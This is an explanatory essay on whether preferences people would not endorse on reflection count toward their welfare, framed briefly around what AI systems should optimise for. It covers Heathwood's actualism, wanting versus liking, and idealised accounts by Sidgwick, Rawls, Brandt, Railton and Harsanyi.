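# Whether preferences people would not endorse on reflection should count in judging welfare and in deciding what AI systems optimise for

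## What it means for a preference to count

People often want things that they would stop wanting if they knew more, felt calmer or noticed why they wanted them. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether getting such things makes a person's life go better. Designers of AI systems face a related choice between serving the preferences that users' behaviour suggests and serving those that users would stand by after thinking them over.

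A woman wants an expensive watch, although she already owns one that keeps good time and has little interest in watchmaking. She wants this one because her colleagues will notice it. She has never thought of it that way, and if a friend asked, she would probably talk about craftsmanship. If she realised that her colleagues' attention was the only reason she wanted it, she would be a little embarrassed and the desire would fade. For now, she wants the watch quite badly and can afford it.

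Her want is an *actual preference*, meaning something she wants now, whatever its origin or quality. It is not an *endorsed preference*, which is one a person would stand by after a stated kind of reflection. The kind has to be stated because it can change the result. If reflection meant only checking the price and the warranty, she might stand by her want. Here it includes an honest look at her motive, and she would not stand by the want after that.

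### Three questions about the watch

People who ask whether her want should count may mean any of three questions, and they often slide from one to another. The first, about welfare, is whether getting the watch is good for her. The second, about evidence, is whether her wanting the watch gives anyone a reason to believe that it would be good for her. The third, about how others should behave, is whether a friend, a shop or a government may act against the want.

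The welfare question is about what is good for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, as distinct from its moral or aesthetic value. In *Faring Well and Getting What You Want* (2014), Chris Heathwood gives the example of a bystander who dies saving a child from a flash flood. Her act was admirable but did her no good. He adds that someone with a great talent for basketball may find the game boring and get nothing out of excelling at it. So a critic can think it shallow to buy a watch to impress colleagues and still accept that the buyer is better off with it.

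"Good for" is also ambiguous, and Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) resolves the ambiguity with two comparisons. Something is good or bad for a person *in itself* if a life that contains it is better or worse for her than a life that is exactly alike except that it lacks it. It is good or bad for her *all things considered* if the life she would lead if she got it, including all the consequences, is better or worse for her than the life she would lead if she did not. The watch could be good for her in itself but bad for her all things considered, for instance if paying for it meant that she could not fix her roof.

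The evidence question is different because a preference can be evidence of welfare without being what welfare consists in, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, since people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. They argue that economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare where people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and it infers their preferences from what they would pay. If the watch buyer would pay $6,000 for a watch priced at $5,000, an analyst counts her as $1,000 better off. She probably meets the first of Hausman and McPherson's conditions, but it is doubtful that she meets the second,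 because she is wrong about what draws her to the watch.

Someone can reject actual preferences as the measure of welfare and still routinely rely on them as evidence of it. A person who thinks only pleasure is good for anyone can treat wanting something as a decent sign that it will bring pleasure. Even a person who thinks only well-informed wants matter has to work mostly from uninformed ones, because most of the wants people have are uninformed.

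Whether to interfere with someone's choice is a question about paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off or safer from harm. A friend who hides the watch buyer's credit card is being paternalistic, while one who simply tells her why she seems to want the watch is not. Even if the watch would certainly do her no good, it would not follow that the friend may hide the card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that someone could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people while forbidding all paternalism. One intermediate position is "soft" paternalism, which Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes as the doctrine that interference can be justifiable only when the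 person's choice was not substantially voluntary. The watch buyer is sober, solvent and under no threat, so a soft paternalist would most likely leave her alone.

What counts as acting "against" her is also less obvious than it looks. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which covers interference contrary to someone's values as well as interference contrary to their will. The friend with the credit card is thwarting what the buyer wants, but may be acting in line with the buyer's values. Whether that excuses the friend is a moral question that a theory of welfare will not settle.

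### Preferences, desires and theories of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, as when the buyer prefers having the watch to keeping her $5,000. A desire, by contrast, can concern a single thing. In ordinary speech "want" covers both, which does little harm for most purposes.

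Some economists treat preferences as simply patterns of choice. Their opponents hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and they point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. The buyer could have chosen the same watch because she cared about craftsmanship or because she cared about her colleagues, so her purchase alone cannot show whether she would stand by her preference.

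A *basic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something because of what it will bring. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is about to go skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows, which does her no good even though she wanted it. For this reason, philosophers who tie welfare to desire usually count only basic desires. Heathwood has some doubt about this restriction. A father who wants to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

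The buyer's desire for the watch is instrumental, since she wants it to attract notice. She may want to be noticed as a route to friendship or promotion, in which case the watch is worth having only if it leads to one of these. Or she may want admiration for its own sake, in which case the watch might give her exactly what she ultimately wants. Reflection would then have to remove her desire for admiration, or at least for admiration gained this way, before anyone could say she had no use for the watch.

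The *desire theory of welfare* is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. On most versions, stronger desires matter more. On standard versions, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, even if the person never learns of it. *Actualism* is the form of the theory that counts the desires people actually have. The main alternative, *idealisation*, instead counts the desires they would have under improved conditions, such as full information. Another variant of idealisation counts what an improved version of the person would want for the actual person.

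The theory has two standard rivals. *Hedonism* holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. *Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not merely because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

### Wanting, liking and approving

When people talk about what someone "really wants", they tend not to distinguish between three states. *Wanting* something is being motivated to get it, *liking* it is enjoying it, and *approving* of it is having favourable thoughts about it that fit one's image of who one is or intends to be. In a series of posts that includes *Basics of Human Reinforcement*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2011) gave an example of every combination of the three, several from his own life.

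| Case | Wanting | Liking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in love, when it goes well | yes | yes | yes |
| An addict who enjoys heroin and wishes he were not addicted | yes | yes | no |
| Disc golf, for a player who never misses a day and spends every round furious | yes | no | yes |
| Coffee, for a drinker who no longer enjoys it or gets a lift from it | yes | no | no |
| Serious non-fiction, for a reader who enjoys it but seldom starts | no | yes | yes |
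| A shift in a soup kitchen, for someone who finds it dull | no | no | yes |
| Heroin, for a non-user who finds it repugnant but would enjoy it | no | yes | no |
| Being tortured | no | no | no |

A hedonist judges welfare by the liking column. The simplest desire theory uses the wanting column, and a theory that counts only endorsed preferences comes closest to using the approving column. The choice of theory makes no difference in the case of love, but it does in the case of coffee. On the simplest desire theory, the joyless morning cup is a small benefit, provided the drinker wants it for its own sake. On the other two views, it is hard to see any benefit in it.

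Heathwood cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argued that the brain can activate wanting without liking and that this helps to explain addiction. Wanting may also have two senses. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so an employee who trudges to a pointless meeting "wants" to attend it. In the other, people want only what genuinely appeals to them. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, bases his version of the desire theory on this distinction.

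Approval is similar to endorsement, but it is a person's current attitude, and it can be as confused or vain as any craving. The watch buyer may well approve of her purchase today because she believes her own story about craftsmanship. A volunteer may approve of her evenings at the soup kitchen mainly because she likes to think of herself as someone who volunteers. Endorsement depends on whether they would still approve after looking honestly at their motives.

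### How a want can fail reflection

The simplest failure is false belief. In a case that Heathwood takes from the literature, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river and does not know that it is polluted. If he were told, he would no longer want to. Weakness of will is harder to correct. Another of Heathwood's characters has all the facts and knows that he needs to have a tooth drilled, but he still wants to stay away from the dentist.

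Manipulation raises doubts about where a want came from. An insomniac who watches infomercials late at night comes to long for a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. He might feel foolish once he understood how the advertising had worked on him, or he might not mind, because he likes the machine. Deprivation can also shape wants, by narrowing what a person can imagine. Philosophers call a preference shaped by a lack of better options an *adaptive preference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. Given the chance to leave and become a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay, but he has no conception of either life. Reading a pamphlet about gardening would probably not be enough to test his preference; he might have to try gardening.

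A desire for status, like the one behind buying the watch, can overlap with false belief. *The Status Signals Paradox*, by Garcia, Weaver and Chen, found that people are mistaken when they expect luxury goods to win them friends. But the buyer in the example may be mistaken only about herself, because her colleagues may notice the watch and be just as impressed as she hopes.

Some people might still endorse their cruel desires on reflection. Heathwood's example is the serial murderer Ted Bundy, who wanted above all to hurt and dominate innocent strangers, and for years did so. Nearly everyone else rejects that desire, but it is much less clear that Bundy would have rejected it himself, however well he understood what he was doing. Heathwood doubts that full and vivid information must always extinguish such desires. He suspects that people who expect it to do so have tacitly defined "reflection"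 to include removing desires for things that are not good to get. Anyone who wants to exclude Bundy's desire when judging his welfare may therefore need a reason that does not depend on what he would have endorsed.

### What "not endorsed" can mean

Saying that a person does not endorse a want can mean that they later regret acting on it. But people can regret holding back as easily as going ahead. Heathwood imagines someone who plans for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but becomes strongly averse to the idea as the day approaches. If he stays on the ground, he may regret it for years. People also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly by chance, so regret is a rough guide to whether anything was wrong with the want.

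It can also mean that the person disowns the want while still having it. This involves a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. The heroin addict who wishes he were free of his craving has one, even if he enjoys every dose and regrets none. The watch buyer has no such desire yet, but she might form one if she saw her motive clearly and still wanted the watch.

Not endorsing a want can also mean merely not approving of it, perhaps because the person has never thought about it. This sense covers far more wants than the other two. Most people have no opinion about their desire for a second piece of toast, so if only approved wants counted, getting the toast would not benefit them. Heathwood makes a similar objection to counting only the desires that people desire to have. Some people live in the moment and never form attitudes towards their own desires, and animals are unable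 to. Under that rule, nothing these people and animals wanted would count towards their welfare, and he finds it implausible that their lives are all worthless.

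## The case for counting what people actually want

The simplest way to let the toast and the animals' wants count is to drop the requirement of approval. Actualism does this, and counts even desires that people would lose on reflection. When Heathwood defended it in 2005, he began by conceding that most writers on the subject think it mistaken, because people plainly want things that are bad for them. James Griffin, one of the philosophers he cites, called this objection "overwhelming".

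### Why start from actual wants

Actualism is attractive partly because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who will never care about it. Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him at all. Heathwood uses this thought against objective-list theories. Nearly everyone wants knowledge and friendship, which would explain why both look like goods for everyone. If someone had no interest in either, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that knowledge and friendship would do that person no good as that they would do some.

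The same thought can count against idealisation, and Griffin himself gave an example. A man who has never learned to like caviar might love it if he trained his palate. If his welfare depends on what he would want once he fully appreciated the taste, then giving him caviar today benefits him, even though he has no interest in it. Idealisers can avoid this result by asking what the man with the trained palate would want for his untrained self. They can also point out that Railton's principle ties a person's good to what he would find attractive "at least if he were rational and aware". The full principle, including that clause, supports their view at least as well as it supports actualism.

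### The simple theory

Heathwood's 2005 version of actualism has three parts:

1. Every satisfied basic desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated basic desire is bad in itself for that person.
2. The value of a satisfied desire equals its intensity, and the value of a frustrated one equals minus its intensity.
3. The welfare in a life, or in any stretch of a life, is the sum of these values.

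Heathwood adds a condition, which he calls concurrence, that the desire must last while the person has its object. If someone wants fame today but no longer wants it when he gets it tomorrow, his desire has not been satisfied. How much a satisfaction counts depends on how strong the desire is while he is getting what he wants and how long the two overlap, not on how long he waited. To allow for changes in strength, Heathwood treats desires as lasting only for very brief intervals, so a long satisfaction is the sum of many short ones.

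Under concurrence, reflection can affect a person's welfare when it actually happens. Suppose the watch buyer wants her colleagues' admiration for its own sake. It benefits her while she both wants it and has it. If a friend persuades her to look honestly at her motive and the desire fades, the admiration stops benefiting her at that point. But if the conversation never happens, the admiration is no less good for her because her desire would not have survived it. An idealiser would say the admiration did not benefit her even before the conversation.

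### The argument from defective desires

Heathwood states the objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not make the person better off. The second is that if actualism is true, no desires are defective. It follows that actualism is false.

He replies by distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. If "defective" means bad to satisfy all things considered, the second premise is false, because satisfying one desire can frustrate many others and the sum includes those frustrations. If it means bad to satisfy even apart from any consequences, he denies the first premise, arguing that there are no such desires, at least where welfare is concerned.

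The thirsty man at the polluted river shows how the sum works, using invented numbers. His desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 6 and would last for the two hours before he could reach clean water. If he drinks, he will be ill for ten hours that night, and his desire not to feel sick will have an intensity of 8. He will also miss a three-hour walk the next morning, and his desire to go on it has an intensity of 3.

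| Desire (intensity × hours) | If he drinks | If he stays thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| To have his thirst quenched (6 × 2) | +12 | −12 |
| Not to feel sick (8 × 10) | −80 | 0 |
| To go on the walk (3 × 3) | −9 | +9 |
| Total | −77 | −3 |

The zero is based on the assumption that a healthy man has no current desire about nausea. If he had one, it would be satisfied, and drinking would look even worse. So the simple theory implies that he is better off staying thirsty, without appealing to what he would want if he knew about the pollution. It also implies that the drink is good in itself. Heathwood asks us to compare only the first few minutes of each life, before any illness sets in. It is hard to deny that the man who has had his drink is doing better so far than the man with a parched throat.

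The total depends on how bad the consequences are. If the polluted water caused only an hour of nausea that ended before the walk, drinking would come to +13 and staying thirsty still to −3, so the man would have been right to drink. An idealiser might reach the same verdict, but only by predicting what the man would want once he knew the facts. In a later version of the case, Heathwood imagines someone who longs for cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. He might or might not still want the pie if he were told, and Heathwood counts it as an advantage that actualism does not depend on the answer.

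In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argues that the desire theory can do without idealisation, and rejects two reasons for discounting desires that rest on false beliefs. The first is that the simple theory cannot deal with such desires, but Murphy thinks it has a principled way of doing so. The second is that a false belief taints the desire it causes, but Murphy sees no reason why a desire should contribute less to someone's well-being merely because of its origin. Suppose a woman takes up the cello because she wrongly believes that her grandfather played it, and she comes to love playing for its own sake. It would be odd to say that playing contributes less to her well-being because she was wrong about her grandfather.

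Subjectivism is the broader view that how well someone's life goes depends entirely on how satisfied their favourable attitudes are. Eden Lin argues that subjectivists need not say that the attitudes that count are those a person would have if fully informed, fully rational or otherwise improved (Lin 2021, in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarising a 2019 paper). Lin rejects subjectivism because of what it implies about the welfare of newborn babies, so the argument is not motivated by a wish to defend it. But Lin thinks a correct list of goods will probably include something like getting what one wants. Anyone who accepts such a list must still decide whether actual or idealised wants count.

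### Dentists, advertising and elevator music

Heathwood treats weakness of will the same way as ignorance. A man who stays away from the dentist avoids some drilling but gets months of toothache, so he is worse off overall. If he were going to die right after the appointment either way, he would be better off spending his last hour on something he wanted to do. That seems right, and it suggests that the only thing wrong with his desire to avoid the drill was its consequences.

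The insomniac who orders the haircutting machine may no longer want it when the parcel arrives. Heathwood expects this to happen usually with desires aroused by advertising. Concurrence, the requirement that a person still want a thing when he gets it, then implies that the machine does the man no good. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, called such disappointing prizes "Dead Sea apples" and thought full information was needed to screen them out. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) explains them differently in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, arguing that some desires are conjunctive, meaning that a person wants two things together and getting only one leaves the desire unsatisfied.

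If the man is glad to see the machine and stays pleased with it, Heathwood accepts that he is better off with it, unless paying for it wrecked his budget. To the objection that the desire is not really the man's own, Heathwood replies that he can only understand this to mean that it conflicts with many of the man's other desires, and the sum already takes account of such conflicts. This reply is too quick, because if brainwashing planted a desire early enough, the person's later desires might form around it and never conflict with it, yet many people would still doubt that it was truly the person's own. Deprivation raises a similar doubt, although Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences count against idealisation rather than for it.

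Heathwood's view of poor taste is more mixed. He imagines twins, one who likes Muzak and mashed potatoes and one who likes Mozart and fine food. The first twin may well be worse off over a lifetime, because he is likely to get bored and simple things may never excite him as much. But if he could never afford concerts and good restaurants, he would probably do better to keep his tastes. Heathwood then compares a single hour in a dentist's waiting room, where one twin relishes the elevator music and the other listens to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones, with equally strong desires and equal enjoyment. Heathwood can see no reason to say that the first twin's hour is worse for him, although it may show worse taste.

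### Cruel and pointless lives

The simple theory's implications about wicked desires are harder to accept. Heathwood takes from the philosopher Fred Feldman the case of a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and spends his life successfully terrorising them. The theory implies that, if no larger frustrations follow, his life goes very well for him. Heathwood accepts this, but points out that it does not make the terrorist's life admirable, make the world better, or give anyone permission to let him carry on. Virtue, dignity and achievement are separate scales for ranking lives, and the terrorist's life ranks very low on some of them.

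He adds that such a case outrages people partly because it is unjust that a terrible person is doing well. A theory on which the terrorist was badly off could not explain that outrage. The argument has some force, but an opponent could answer that the case is unjust simply because the terrorist enjoys himself and gets his way. The two sides disagree about whether enjoying oneself and getting one's way amount to being well off.

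Heathwood also applies the separate scales to John Rawls's example of a man whose only aim is to count blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. He looks for a sense of "pointless" that would make the counting bad for the man. The counting is not a failed means to some further end, since the man wants to count for its own sake. It is morally neutral, but so are stamp collecting and rock climbing. It may lack excellence, which would make his life less excellent, but stopping him would probably still harm him.

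This reply may seem able to absorb any counterexample, because the actualist can move whatever looks bad about a life to another scale. Heathwood answers that many writers on well-being separate it from virtue and achievement in the same way. He also keeps his idea of welfare from being empty by accepting that if something would be good for a person, that person has a reason to bring it about. So the grass counter has a reason to count, and the terrorist has a reason to terrorise, though others have no reason to help him. Readers who cannot believe that the terrorist has any such reason will have to reject either the theory or the link between welfare and reasons.

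People who want to be badly off also pose a puzzle. A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes a miserable job to punish himself. The job satisfies his desire to suffer, but the boredom and drudgery frustrate many of his other desires, so he is badly off overall, as the theory should imply. Now suppose that at some moment he has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, which put his welfare at −6, and also wants, at intensity 10, for his welfare at that moment to be negative. If it is negative, he gains 10 and rises to +4. But then it is not negative, so the desire is frustrated after all. Heathwood replies that this is a puzzle about desire, whatever one thinks of welfare, because a man whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied raises the same problem. Heathwood leaves both puzzles unsolved.

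### Desires about distant things

Heathwood says in the 2005 paper that he thinks the simple theory is probably false, because people have desires about remote matters that seem to have no effect on how well their own lives go, not because people can be ignorant, weak or wicked. In the best-known case, from Derek Parfit, a man meets a sick stranger on a train and wants her to recover. She does, but he never hears of it. Even if he goes on hoping for years, it is hard to believe that her recovery improved his life. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, by Forrester (2023), uses a purer example from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms to be prime, and it is.

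Defenders of the desire theory disagree about what to do with such desires. One common proposal is to count only desires about the person's own life. Heathwood objects in his 2019 paper that a supporter who badly wants her team to win surely benefits when it does, though the match is not about her. Forrester keeps concurrence and also requires awareness. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own, and on this view only the second desire bears on the parent's welfare. Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the unrestricted theory.

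Someone who accepts one of these restrictions gives up the claim that every basic desire counts, but this gives them no reason to adopt an endorsement test. The man on the train would still endorse his hope that the stranger recovers, however long he reflected on it. If her recovery does not make him better off, then endorsing a desire is not enough to make its satisfaction good for the person who has it.

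### Four cases of wanting without much appeal

In 2005 Heathwood assumed that everyone knew what wanting was. His 2019 paper deals with cases in which it is unclear what counts as wanting.

Parfit imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire, the injection and its after-effects would be neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful after an hour without a dose, but Parfit would supply plenty of the drug, so this would never happen. The person's life would otherwise be unchanged. On the simple theory, Parfit would be doing them a great favour, since they would satisfy an intense desire every day. Parfit thought this plainly false. He proposed counting only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, because someone might prefer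 on the whole to live without the drug even if that meant satisfying fewer desires.

Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Quinn did not mention any music the man hoped to hear, and could not see how this disposition gave the man even a slight reason to turn on a radio. Quinn was arguing against a theory of reasons for action, but Heathwood applies the example to welfare. If benefits give people reasons, then turning on radios does not benefit this man.

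Two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza. One says he is full and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening but never changes his mind about giving it up. The simple theory seems to imply that he served his own interests, since he did what he most wanted to do, yet giving up the slice looks like a small sacrifice.

The last case is a smoker who gives up. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he wants even more not to smoke, and he doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the craving has an intensity of 7 and the resolve 8. On the simple theory, each hour subtracts 7 from his welfare and adds 8, so the month is slightly good for him. Yet he would call it dreadful and never want to repeat it. Heathwood adds that he dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of the month, before giving up could protect his health. It is then hard to see what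 was good for him about those weeks.

The smoker's case is also awkward for people who favour endorsed preferences. He stands by his resolve and disowns his craving, so if only endorsed preferences counted, and counted at their full strength, he would have had an excellent month. An idealiser could reply that in the second version he would not have wanted to abstain if he had known about the aneurysm, or that he wanted to abstain only as a means to good health. The first reply does not help with the original case, in which he lives on and is right about the risk of cancer. The second is more promising, although Heathwood has doubts about excluding instrumental desires because of the case of the father who longs to see top grades.

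### Counting only what attracts

Heathwood's answer in 2019 is to count only what genuinely appeals to a person. The employee trudging to a pointless meeting wants to attend it only in what Heathwood calls the behavioural sense, in which the strength of a desire depends on which things the person would choose over others. In the sense that matters for welfare, the strength of a desire is the strength of the attraction. To show that he did not invent the distinction to save his theory, he quotes a remark Parfit imagined one friend making to another as they plan a day out: "I don't want us to do what I want us to do". The remark makes sense, so "want" must have more than one meaning.

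The distinction changes the result in all four cases. The radio man feels no enthusiasm for radios, so turning them on does nothing for him. Only the cigarettes appeal to the smoker, and once his resolve is excluded he loses 7 an hour, which fits his own account of the month. Heathwood still thinks giving up smoking was probably worth it, because it spares him the frustrations of cancer later. The man who gave away the pizza missed out on what attracted him, so his generosity was a real sacrifice. But if he had been delighted to see his friend eat it and would have felt guilty eating it himself, giving it away might have been best for him. Heathwood accepts this, and uses it to argue against theories that exclude all moral or altruistic desires from a person's welfare. Mariqueo-Russell explains self-sacrifice differently, by denying that desires always motivate people in proportion to their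 strength. On that view, giving up the slice would not show that the man wanted to do so most.

Heathwood concludes that Parfit's addict benefits from taking the drug if it or its effects really appeal to him, even if he wishes he were not addicted, but not if he takes it without any enthusiasm. Heathwood thinks the word "addict" misleads people, because Parfit has removed the illness, the rising doses and the damage to the rest of the person's life. The case is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

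### How much this concedes

Heathwood no longer thinks that getting what one wants is good for one whatever the want is like. The resolve not to smoke and the urge to turn on radios are both actual preferences, but he counts neither. The coffee drinker who no longer likes coffee probably doesn't benefit from his morning cup either, if he makes it only out of habit. Many everyday wants may be like this, and critics who said that some wants do not count were right about them.

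But the wants he excludes are not the ones people would reject on reflection. The smoker would stand by his resolve however long he thought about it, yet satisfying it does nothing for him in itself. The watch buyer would be embarrassed by her longing to be noticed, but it counts in full if it really draws her. Disapproval can still matter, as one attitude to weigh among others. An addict who is disgusted by his addiction has a real aversion that each dose frustrates, and that aversion counts against the dose according to its strength. On the view that only endorsed preferences count, satisfying a strong craving would add nothing even if the person only mildly disapproved of it.

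The new view also brings the desire theory closer to hedonism. Heathwood thinks that someone who is attracted to something and believes they have it is taking pleasure in it. The two views still differ when people are mistaken, since someone can enjoy a success that never happened. But they agree about a being that pursues goals with no feeling for any of them. Heathwood imagines one that plays chess to win but does not enjoy victory or mind defeat. He thinks that winning does it no good, and that nothing would.

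Restricting the theory to attraction makes welfare harder to measure. Choices can at best rank options, and they track attraction poorly. In Heathwood's example, a museum visitor named Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else that day. If choice determined how strong her desire was, being safe from dinosaurs would benefit her tremendously from the moment she had the thought. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and the thought doesn't move her. Economists have favoured the behavioural sense of desire partly because they can observe choices, but Heathwood replies that being easy to measure is no sign that a theory of welfare is true.

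## The case for counting only what people would endorse on reflection

Under Heathwood's restriction to what attracts people, the watch buyer's longing to be noticed still counts in full. Philosophers who cannot accept that have mostly turned to idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, names Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among those who developed or supported it. All thought that a theory tying a person's good to desire has to allow for ignorance, which can lead people to want the wrong things, but they proposed quite different ways of correcting for it.

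### Foresight, plans and therapy

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked what "good" would mean if it depended on desire. He rejected the answer that a person's good is whatever he now desires, and thought it better to say that it is what the person would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters a great deal because someone who dreams of running a vineyard can learn about the hours and the rainfall from a book and still not know how he will feel about pruning in February. Sidgwick did not finally adopt a desire theory, but most later desire theorists followed him in preferring informed desires to actual ones.

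Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts and had considered what carrying out each plan would be like. He might find the vineyard delightful by itself but drop it from his plan once he saw that it meant living far from his children. The best plan is the one that best realises his "more fundamental desires", so reflection mostly reorders his aims and leaves the deepest ones unchanged. Rawls accepted that strange aims might survive reflection, so if the man who counts blades of grass would still choose that life after a proper review, counting grass is his good.

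Brandt's test can also rule out more deeply rooted desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they bear on the desire, without anyone praising, scolding or rewarding him for the outcome. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would fade under this procedure and rational otherwise. He expected some desires to fade, including those acquired from unusual experiences or from deprivation in childhood.

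A man who grew up poor still craves money, although he has more than he can spend. Whenever he feels the craving, he pictures his bank balance, what another million would buy and how little he would care about it. If the craving is gone after some months, Brandt would call the same craving irrational in a man just like him who never tried the exercise. Heathwood's actualism implies that each further million is good for that second man, as long as it attracts him and frustrates none of his other desires. This example separates the two theories because the craving can be satisfied without frustrating anything else he wants. Many of the standard examples do not, because the foolish desire in them also frustrates the person's other desires.

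A desire can survive exposure to the facts simply because it is hard to change, so passing Brandt's test proves less than it may seem to. Idealisers also disagree about how much reflection may change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that some require the improved preferences to agree with a person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change too.

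### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the trouble with Griffin's caviar by making the informed person an adviser. The account has four steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, with all of A's present wants.
2. Imagine A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. Railton calls this improved version A+.
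3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
4. Find the facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to answer as he does. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy such an interest.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but cannot tell that he is also dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows about the dehydration and what would happen if it continued. He knows that milk is hard to digest and would make Lonnie worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease the homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear fluids. He might well conclude that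 in Lonnie's place he would want to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. If so, the clear fluids are good for Lonnie and the milk is not.

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because becoming A+ has changed his needs. A+ presumably has no wish for more information, since he already has all of it, but he might still want A to want it. Likewise, Lonnie may badly need a street map even though Lonnie-Plus would have no use for one.

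Wanting someone to want a thing also differs from wanting them to get it. An adviser might want an insomniac to sleep but also want him to stop longing for sleep, because the longing keeps him awake. Heathwood states the theory in terms of what the adviser would want the person to get, and this version fits the insomniac's case more easily.

On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The adviser's wishes do not make anything good. Railton compares the adviser to someone who knows all the physics and estimates how likely a lump of uranium is to decay at a certain rate, where the physics explains the estimate rather than the other way round.

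Because interests are facts of this kind, Railton can use them to explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. His wants match his interests, perhaps because he knows the standard treatment or just by luck. Believing this alone would not help him, since Lonnie could be just as confident about the milk.

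### True preferences

Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, wanted to judge moral rules by how far people would get what they prefer, so he had to decide which preferences to count. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he counted only a person's *true* preferences, which are those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He distinguished these from *manifest* preferences, the actual preferences that show in a person's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion.

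Harsanyi thought this respected what he called preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the ultimate test of what is good for him. He did not deny that people want things that are bad for them, but he thought this could only mean that what they are trying to get conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level.

Harsanyi later called these informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best one. B would do nothing for him and A would work, so his informed preference is for A. The example is a little too easy, because Ron wants either medicine only as a means to getting well, and an actualist who counts only basic desires would also recommend A.

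Harsanyi then added a more contentious requirement, that preferences be genuine. Some people pretend to have tastes they think fashionable or sophisticated, and may end up convincing themselves. He would not treat such tastes as real preferences. The watch buyer's supposed love of craftsmanship would probably fail this requirement. Her wish for her colleagues' attention is genuine, so Harsanyi would still need to ask whether it would survive full information and careful thought.

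Richard Arneson proposed a similar standard, "ideally considered preferences". Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that these are the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after ideally extended deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no mistakes in reasoning. The words "on her own behalf" exclude wishes such as the train passenger's hope that a stranger will recover, which were a problem for Heathwood's simple theory.

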